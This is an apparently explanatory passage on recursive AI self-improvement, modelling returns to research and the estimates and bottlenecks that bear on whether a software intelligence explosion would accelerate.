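growth rate = k × L^a ÷ A^b

More effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. If effort and performance are both growing at steady rates, L^a and A^b must be rising equally fast, since otherwise the growth rate would change. When effort doubles, L^a rises by a factor of 2^a, so performance must double a/b times for A^b to match that increase.

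This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent so far. (When yearly effort grows at a steady rate, the total doubles as often as yearly effort does.) If a = 1 and b = 0.5, then r = 2, and performance doubles twice for each doubling of effort.

So far the research effort comes from outside, so there is no loop yet. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. An AI that gets twice as much work out of each chip then supplies twice as much research effort, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), which rises with A if a is larger than b, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

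Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. In the table, a = 1 and the first doubling always takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply performance by about a thousand.

| b | r | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with effort fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | about 1,000 years |
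| 1.25 | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years | about 4,200 years |

With b = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Any number of doublings then takes no more than about 41 months in total, so performance in the model becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year. With b = 1, extra effort and extra difficulty cancel exactly, and performance keeps doubling once a year. With b = 1.25, performance keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

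The last column shows what would happen if research effort stayed at its starting level and the first doubling again took 12 months. Even with r at 0.8, the loop cuts a wait of thousands of years to 25 years. So when r is below 1, the loop can still be useful and progress can continue, but the loop can't speed itself up without outside help. In practice, people also add researchers and chips, which the table leaves out.

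Yudkowsky's uploads are a special case. Their effort grows in step with the speed of their chips, and each doubling takes the same 18 months of thought as the last, so a = 1 and b = 0 in the equation. Each doubling therefore takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and r has no upper limit. The model leaves out rising difficulty, which is the omission Hanson complained about. Ord points out that the real Moore's law has needed more and more labour to keep going.

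### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling performance doubles research effort. When tools do only part of the work, effort rises by less. If doubling A raises L by half a doubling, or 41%, then r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. In general, growth accelerates when r times the fraction of a doubling that L gains each time A doubles is more than 1.

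This lets us put numbers on the dispute about Intel. Yudkowsky guessed that chips from ten years in the future would shorten a doubling from 18 months to 17. Ten years is between six and seven doublings of Moore's law, so his guess implies that each doubling in computing power sped up research by less than 1%. With a = 1, Intel's loop would then accelerate only if r were above about 80, which nobody would expect. If research sped up almost in proportion to computing power, as Jed thought, an r only a little above 1 would be enough. The steady pace of Moore's law is compatible with both guesses and rules out only a strong effect on research combined with a low b.

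The equation therefore limits Naam's argument. Intel's history shows that tools can improve the making of tools for decades without any acceleration, but not that this will still be true when the fraction of each doubling that feeds back into research is close to 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn Yudkowsky's test into a measurement that an AI company could make. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when the technology is 1% better and all outside inputs stay the same. If they arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates. The investor with the reinvested bonds is exactly at this threshold, because 1% more money earns 1% more interest, so the savings grow at a steady 4% a year.

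A loop often has several steps, and its strength is the product of the responses at each one. For example, if 1% better algorithms make AI models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up research by 0.5%, then 1% better algorithms speed up research by 0.4%. One weak step is enough to make the whole loop weak. If there are several loops, their strengths add up.

The researchers then made a rough estimate for the software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. They measured AI's abilities with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth about 4.5 points. Taking r as 1, they calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% before progress could speed itself up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus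 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess was that, in recent years, each point gained by AI models had raised productivity by about 9%. They based this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, since 9% compounded 16 times is roughly a fourfold increase. They thought even 9% was probably too high, because it relies on people judging their own productivity. They also expected the gain per point to keep growing, so a figure below the threshold in September 2026 may later rise above it.

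### Why growth can't reach infinity

Naam argued in a 2014 discussion published by Gizmodo that people should use "singularity" only for "a divide by zero", where something goes to infinity, and not for software that is just very clever or very dangerous. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity whenever r is above 1 and AI does all the research. Physics appears to rule that out, and Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models believes it will happen.

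Ord has an argument that doesn't depend on knowing the physical limits. A real loop of improvement moves in steps, though the equation treats it as continuous. Someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help find the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, and the volume rises one step each time it does.

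If every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a limited number of trips fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. The total could reach infinity in a finite time only if the trips shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because almost any real improvement needs some minimum time.

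But a minimum time per loop may not be much comfort, because growth can be far too fast for anyone to follow by the time it stops accelerating. If each trip round the loop in the example with b = 0.5 doubles performance and takes at least a month, the first eight doublings take about 38 months. After that, performance doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 in a year.

The loop would also hit a limit somewhere. The algorithms might approach the best that a particular design allows, or the training data might lack what a system needs to learn. Ord sketches four stages, in which AI improves at the speed of human research, accelerates as machines take over, grows at a steady and much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It could level off far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if its progress didn't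 keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and had no further effect, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

A fast loop also gets past temporary obstacles sooner. Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stalling in 2020 for ten years, until someone made a breakthrough. Uploads who think 64 times as fast as people would make that breakthrough in about two months, but only if it depends on thinking, or on something else that speeds up with it.

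### What the model leaves out

In the simple version of the equation, research depends only on thinking. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter too, and that the computing power they need may not fall as algorithms improve. In that case, the model overstates how easily software progress alone could accelerate.

The model also treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it implies that a university with enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which isn't plausible. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about apes. By his figure, people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes, but no chimp could do in 100 years what a person does in 95.

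This omission could make the model wrong in either direction. A vast number of mediocre AI researchers might achieve much less than we'd expect from their number. But Ord notes that A usually measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. If AI can also make itself more intelligent, the equation may underestimate progress.

Better AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to a larger version of their model, where the added loops can push the total above the threshold even if the software loop is too weak alone. Vinding treats the need to advance the whole economy as an obstacle to an explosion. In the larger model, the economy is both an obstacle and a slow source of acceleration.

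Finally, a and b can change. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can greatly improve one but not the other. Progress might accelerate at first. But even if AI reduced the computing power needed for the first process to zero, the second would still use as much as before, so training could become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

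The opposite can also happen if AI learns to do the work that was the bottleneck. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion. An r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is evidence against one, but only while research keeps getting harder at the rate it did during the measurement.

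## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

In 2010 Chalmers filled in the steps Good had skipped, using three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that people will build AI within centuries, AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of that, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort stops this.

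The step from AI+ to AI++ is a loop. Someone builds a machine slightly more intelligent than its designer, and that machine builds a successor that is better by the same proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. This depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

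Chalmers admitted that diminishing returns could break the thesis. A 10% improvement might lead to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and even an endless series of these would raise intelligence by only about 21%. But he thought that small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects. Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. He also pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

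Intelligence has no agreed unit, so claims about percentage increases in it are hard to test. Chalmers noticed that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The returns to research, r, are easier to measure because they concern things people can count, like the transistors on a chip. If every generation takes equally long to build, improvements of 10% per generation produce steady exponential growth, as does the growth equation when AI does all the research and r is at the threshold of 1.

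### Chips, drugs and crops

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen, Michael Webb and Charles Jones (who had published the growth equation), compared how fast technologies improved with how much research they needed, measured by spending. The paper defined research productivity as the progress from each unit of research effort. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law kept its pace only because the industry spent much more on research.

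The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion and adds examples from other fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where people catch the easy fish first and the rest are harder to catch. AI systems doing research may be better at remembering what others have found, but they too would be left with the harder discoveries.

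The fishing comparison leaves out that, in a feedback loop, the number of people fishing also grows. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, in what may be the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of transistor counts lowered research productivity by only about 13%. If each had also doubled research effort, progress would have become about 75% faster each time.

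Chan and colleagues point out that the spending figures include physical equipment as well as labour, so an r of 5 is too high for a loop that adds only AI researchers. r also looks much lower in farming than in chips. A dollar of research in 1991 produced about half as much growth in yields as it had in 1971. If yields rose by half over those twenty years, r was only about 0.6. Research got harder in both fields, but by such different amounts that a fully automated loop would accelerate in chips and slow down in farming.

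### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often turns out to be temporary. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model, it would reach infinity in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

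This is a good reason to doubt that any acceleration would last, but a weaker reason to doubt that a burst could make AI a thousand times more efficient before stopping.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since engineers who can't speed up a tenth of an algorithm's work can make the whole algorithm at most ten times faster. He expects physical limits to slow progress too. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers pack in too many transistors, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

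These physical limits would matter less to the software loop, which doesn't need better hardware. Algorithms have limits too, and some may already be close to them after decades of work. Nobody knows how much room language models have left to improve, but they have had plenty so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

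Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

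### What chess ratings show

The computer scientist Edward Felten had already made a similar argument on the blog of CITP, a centre for technology policy at Princeton. A chess player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while the programs' computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

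Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Suppose the rate at which a machine of intelligence I can improve itself is proportional to the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I

Each doubling of intelligence then adds the same amount to the rate of progress. The machine does get better at improving itself, but there is no explosion. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, for example, it rises by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2 for linear growth.

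Whether each improvement in machine design makes the next one harder is a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more people can achieve with more computing resources. Felten, who had studied the field, found it very plausible that it does. Many problems have so many possible solutions that each further gain takes exponentially more work to find. If machine design is such a problem, millions of von Neumanns might achieve only a little more than one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

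The chess example is less convincing than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 100 points of lead multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers had noticed this problem with scales.

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers of the same quality, so the software loop may not need better designers. Felten says chess algorithms improved exponentially, and that is the kind of progress such a loop needs. His objection would still apply if doubling the number of researchers barely increased what they achieved.

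### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Thorstad has a better case against the evidence that defenders of an intelligence explosion have offered. Chalmers's main example was Turing, who worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A large return then doesn't show that returns stay large. Thorstad also observes that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Turing's design ability may have been far above average, in which case the example doesn't show that a small difference had a large effect.

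The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. He supposed that AI's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, which means recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, progress accelerates. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

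But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance increased and that Bostrom misread the history. He also denies that hardware capacity measures intelligence. In the growth equation, Bostrom's assumptions amount to a = 1 and b = 0, the same as for Yudkowsky's uploads. If a is 1, the history of chips implies a b of about 0.2. That would slow Bostrom's explosion but not prevent it, so Thorstad's case depends much more on his claim about intelligence than on the 18-fold rise.

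Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers might quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain, train an AI on the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason why they would continue for long enough. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad considers this possible but sees no evidence for it.

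### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution, which has already produced human intelligence. The evolution of brains doesn't seem to have slowed down, as it should have if brains became much harder to improve as they got better. Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, came about 3.2 million years before Homo erectus, and modern humans followed only about 1.8 million years later. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

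However, natural selection may have acted on brains far more strongly once early humans competed mainly by being clever, which could hide a steep rise in the difficulty of improving them. Yudkowsky answered this objection with a result from population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations in a population of N.

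In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. If each change to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would nearly have stopped.

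He also thought that if returns had diminished, other species would have almost caught up while humans struggled with the harder steps. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has poison good enough to displace the rest. But only one species has human intelligence, and its brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

Yudkowsky saw a weakness in this. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, even a mutation that raises intelligence only trivially can bring a large reproductive advantage and spread. There is also a selection effect. Only a species that reached human intelligence can study how it got there, so we would see a successful history even if most lineages got stuck.

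Something that was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky expected the opposite because engineers can plan ahead. His example was the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced. But our ancestors' brains didn't design the brains that came after them, so evolution wasn't the kind of loop Good had in mind. At most, it is evidence that b was low somewhere between apes and humans. It doesn't show how much faster AI research would go with more or cleverer researchers.

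### Estimating r for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) used data from AI itself to compare how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers had grown. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the computing power.

They collected estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields:

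| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition | Training, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, another estimate | Training, 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go | Training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Language models | Training, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Language models | Cost of running them, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

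Eth and Davidson based their estimate mostly on language models. The 8-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better prompts, and one of these can help as much as a fivefold increase in computing power. The 3.6-month figure is probably too short, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months.

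They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1. Limited computing power for experiments and the time needed to train each model could still hold back the software loop, but they thought researchers could plausibly find ways around both.

A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), turned this into a forecast. It gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The forecast assumes that software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast when AI takes over the research, with a middle value of 8. Such a jump could compress several years of progress into one even if r were below 1.

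The latest figures are in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson. The paper uses results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

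The central estimates average a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the present pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

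The next table shows how much this depends on r. It keeps a at 1.4 and changes only b, and the first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 2 days | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 11 days | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 2 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 6.4 years |
| 0.7 | 16 years | 46 years |

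Every value here except 0.7 falls within or very close to all three 90% intervals, so the same data are consistent with a thousandfold gain in efficiency within a year or in more than six years.

Yudkowsky illustrated a threshold like this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. As the team pulled out a control rod in small steps, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand when this would happen, but nobody can make a similar calculation for AI research.

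### Why the estimates are weak

The estimate of 1.4 for a is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though larger teams usually duplicate some of one another's work. AI companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from computing power. If a were 1 and b stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1, although a new fit to the data would probably lower b as well.

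Cunningham and colleagues propose counting every input, weighted by how much companies spend on it. Suppose training efficiency triples and a company's staff doubles every year. If staff are the only input, r is about 1.6. But in the figures they collected, the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing some models. If computing power makes up the rest of the cost and grows as fast as the stock of chips, research effort grows about 2.8-fold a year and r falls to about 1.1.

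Estimates of the growth in efficiency vary even more. One is 2.5-fold a year for the main training of the largest models, and another is tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. With effort growing 2.8-fold a year, r would be about 0.9 using the first estimate and 2.2 using the second.

Past gains may also have depended on the growing supply of chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large improvements when developers use a lot of computing power and small ones when they use little. In an earlier post, Davidson's median estimate for r was about 3 before he allowed for fixed hardware. He then lowered it because researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have no new scales to explore. A separate uncertainty is how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

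Other errors would make estimates of r too low instead. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and the growth equation ignores anything that better researchers can do but a larger number of researchers can't. Chan and colleagues also warn that counting people who have published papers, as Ho and Whitfill did, could push the estimate in either direction, because progress in a field often comes from people who publish elsewhere.

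Even a perfect measurement would describe research by people, at a time when the workforce grew much more slowly than it would in an explosion. Economists have mostly tested the growth equation on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. According to Chan and colleagues, full automation could make the AI research workforce a hundred times larger in months or years, whereas the American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. With a workforce that large, AI researchers might get in one another's way far more than people do now, or run into problems they can only solve one after another.

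Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Companies added researchers and computing power at the same time, so past data can't easily separate their effects. An experiment could give research teams of different sizes the same chips and the same problem, and measure how much more the larger teams achieve.

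## What the loop needs from outside itself

An experiment like that would also test the fourth premise, that no outside bottleneck stops the process early. If a team with ten times as many researchers and the same chips did hardly any better, computing power would be the bottleneck, and it would limit large numbers of AI researchers too. AI research also depends on chip factories, electricity and people who check the results, and most other sciences need physical experiments.

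### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 50 times as fast. That part now takes 1.8 days and the rest still takes ten, so the whole project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take ten days, so it could go at most ten times as fast.

This is Amdahl's law, which *Amdahl's law for AI agents* traces to an observation that Gene Amdahl made about parallel computing in 1967. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of S, then:

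speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

If AI can speed up only 40% of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process about 1.7 times as fast. Duraisamy's examples of the slow work that remains include collecting samples from the ocean floor, building a $10 billion telescope and certifying that an aircraft is safe.

For a feedback loop, diminishing returns matter as much as the ceiling on the speedup. In the 100-day project, the ten slow days make up 85% of the time once AI has sped up the rest. If AI then becomes another ten times faster, the project speeds up by only 16%.

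But the amount of each type of work a project needs often varies, whereas Amdahl's law assumes it is fixed. For example, a team that can analyse data at almost no cost may learn as much from fewer experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another, in this case how far extra researchers can make up for missing computing power in AI research. If the elasticity is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, and researchers hired after it runs out add nothing. Between zero and one, extra researchers increase output, but only up to a limit. At one or above, there is no limit.

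In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson models research effort with a standard formula, (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is the number of researchers, K is computing power, σ is the elasticity and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when only the number of researchers grows. The row for σ = 0.83 is Davidson's own example.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Ceiling |
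| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | about 320,000 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the real value. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when wages rose and computing became much cheaper. If researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee.

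They did, and the elasticity came out at 2.58. But the best models were also growing, and researchers may need to test ideas on models of nearly that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The elasticity was then −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

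The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. If buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace other things, but if they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

Which version is right matters because, with an elasticity below one, the software loop can explode only if research gets easier as algorithms improve (a negative b in the growth equation). Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

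Neither estimate is solid, partly because there are only 27 data points, one per company per year. Companies don't publish how they divide their computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently, although they describe the results as similar in every check. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but the formula above puts that ceiling at about 300 times the starting level, which allows a very large acceleration.

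Ho and Whitfill later looked at the middle case, with an elasticity of one and computing power accounting for about two thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, or 26%, so r would have to be above 3 for the software loop to speed itself up. The central estimates in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues were between 1.2 and 1.9.

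Better algorithms could loosen this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have done this in the past. They wouldn't help if every experiment had to use a fixed fraction of the computing power that trains the best model. Learning more from small experiments would also help. A team that can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments, so a lot depends on whether AI would be better at this than people.

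*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing time. The slow company has less skilled staff and 500 million chips, but only about a week to use them. It would surely achieve much less than the normal company, which has 10 million chips and a year. The automated company has 50 times as much time to think as the normal one and 50 times as many workers, all of them world-class. The post's best guess is that it would make progress about 20 times as fast as the normal company. This is good evidence that thinking time matters, but going from normal to automated may help much less than going from slow to normal. If researchers already have enough time to plan each experiment well, they won't learn its result from another 49 years of planning.

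### Chips, factories and electricity

The supply of chips isn't fixed either, and AI could help increase it. In Forethought's 2025 paper on the three types of intelligence explosion, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated what each feedback loop could do alone once AI does all the work in it. "Room to grow" is their estimate of how much a loop could multiply effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, before reaching physical limits.

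| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip design | Months to adapt factories, then many more to make the chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it needs the fewest new ideas. If robots can build everything in a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate. Davidson and his co-authors give software and chip design together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90% chance.

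They call these numbers very rough, and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The trillion for software is especially uncertain. To reach it, they assume that the first AI as good as top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and that software can then become ten million times more efficient than the human brain.

The delays also make a big difference to how an explosion would begin. If robots took two years to build a set of factories, and each round doubled the supply of chips, the supply would grow by 41% a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. So the production loop might start out slower than the investment boom that came before it.

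Davidson and his co-authors find three scenarios plausible. In one, progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and gradually speeds up as AI shortens the delays. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until better chips arrive. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to cut the delays in making chips.

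The growth that comes from investment has slowed. Epoch AI put it at about sixfold a year in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may be a lull before the next generation of Nvidia's chips. But the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

All these chips need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running them took over ten gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July the total was in the tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Money may run short as well. In June, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the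 cash from their operations within months. After that, they would need savings, loans or new investors to keep building at the same pace.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that science could speed up enormously even if none of these loops accelerates. Their argument rests mainly on comparing growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold, so each year companies can run about 25 times as many AI workers as the year before.

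As long as AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers, the total grows almost as fast as AI research does. The table shows MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates of yearly growth in early 2025, and two scenarios for the decade after AI catches up.

| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
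| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power for training | 4.5 times | no growth | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | at least 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| Human researchers | 1.04 times | 1.04 times | 1.04 times |

The slow scenario has no software loop, but fivefold growth each year for ten years still multiplies AI research effort by about ten million. Using a version of the growth equation, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the slow scenario's increase is still about a thousand times larger.

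Even this scenario may assume growth that is too fast. It assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade after the computing power for training stops growing, although past improvements may have depended on that growth. It also assumes that the computing power for running AI rises a thousandfold. Starting from the level of January 2026, and with no improvement in the chips, that would take as much electricity as 2,000 New York Cities. But the argument has a wide margin for errors like these, because even if AI research effort grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about 9,500-fold in ten years.

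The allowance for experiments and equipment is a much bigger problem, both because it is a guess and because no fixed allowance is enough if research has a ceiling. Suppose thinking and physical resources matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, and physical resources don't grow. Ten million times as much thinking would then raise research effort less than 32-fold, far short of 600-fold. Reaching 600-fold would require an elasticity of about 0.95 or many more laboratories.

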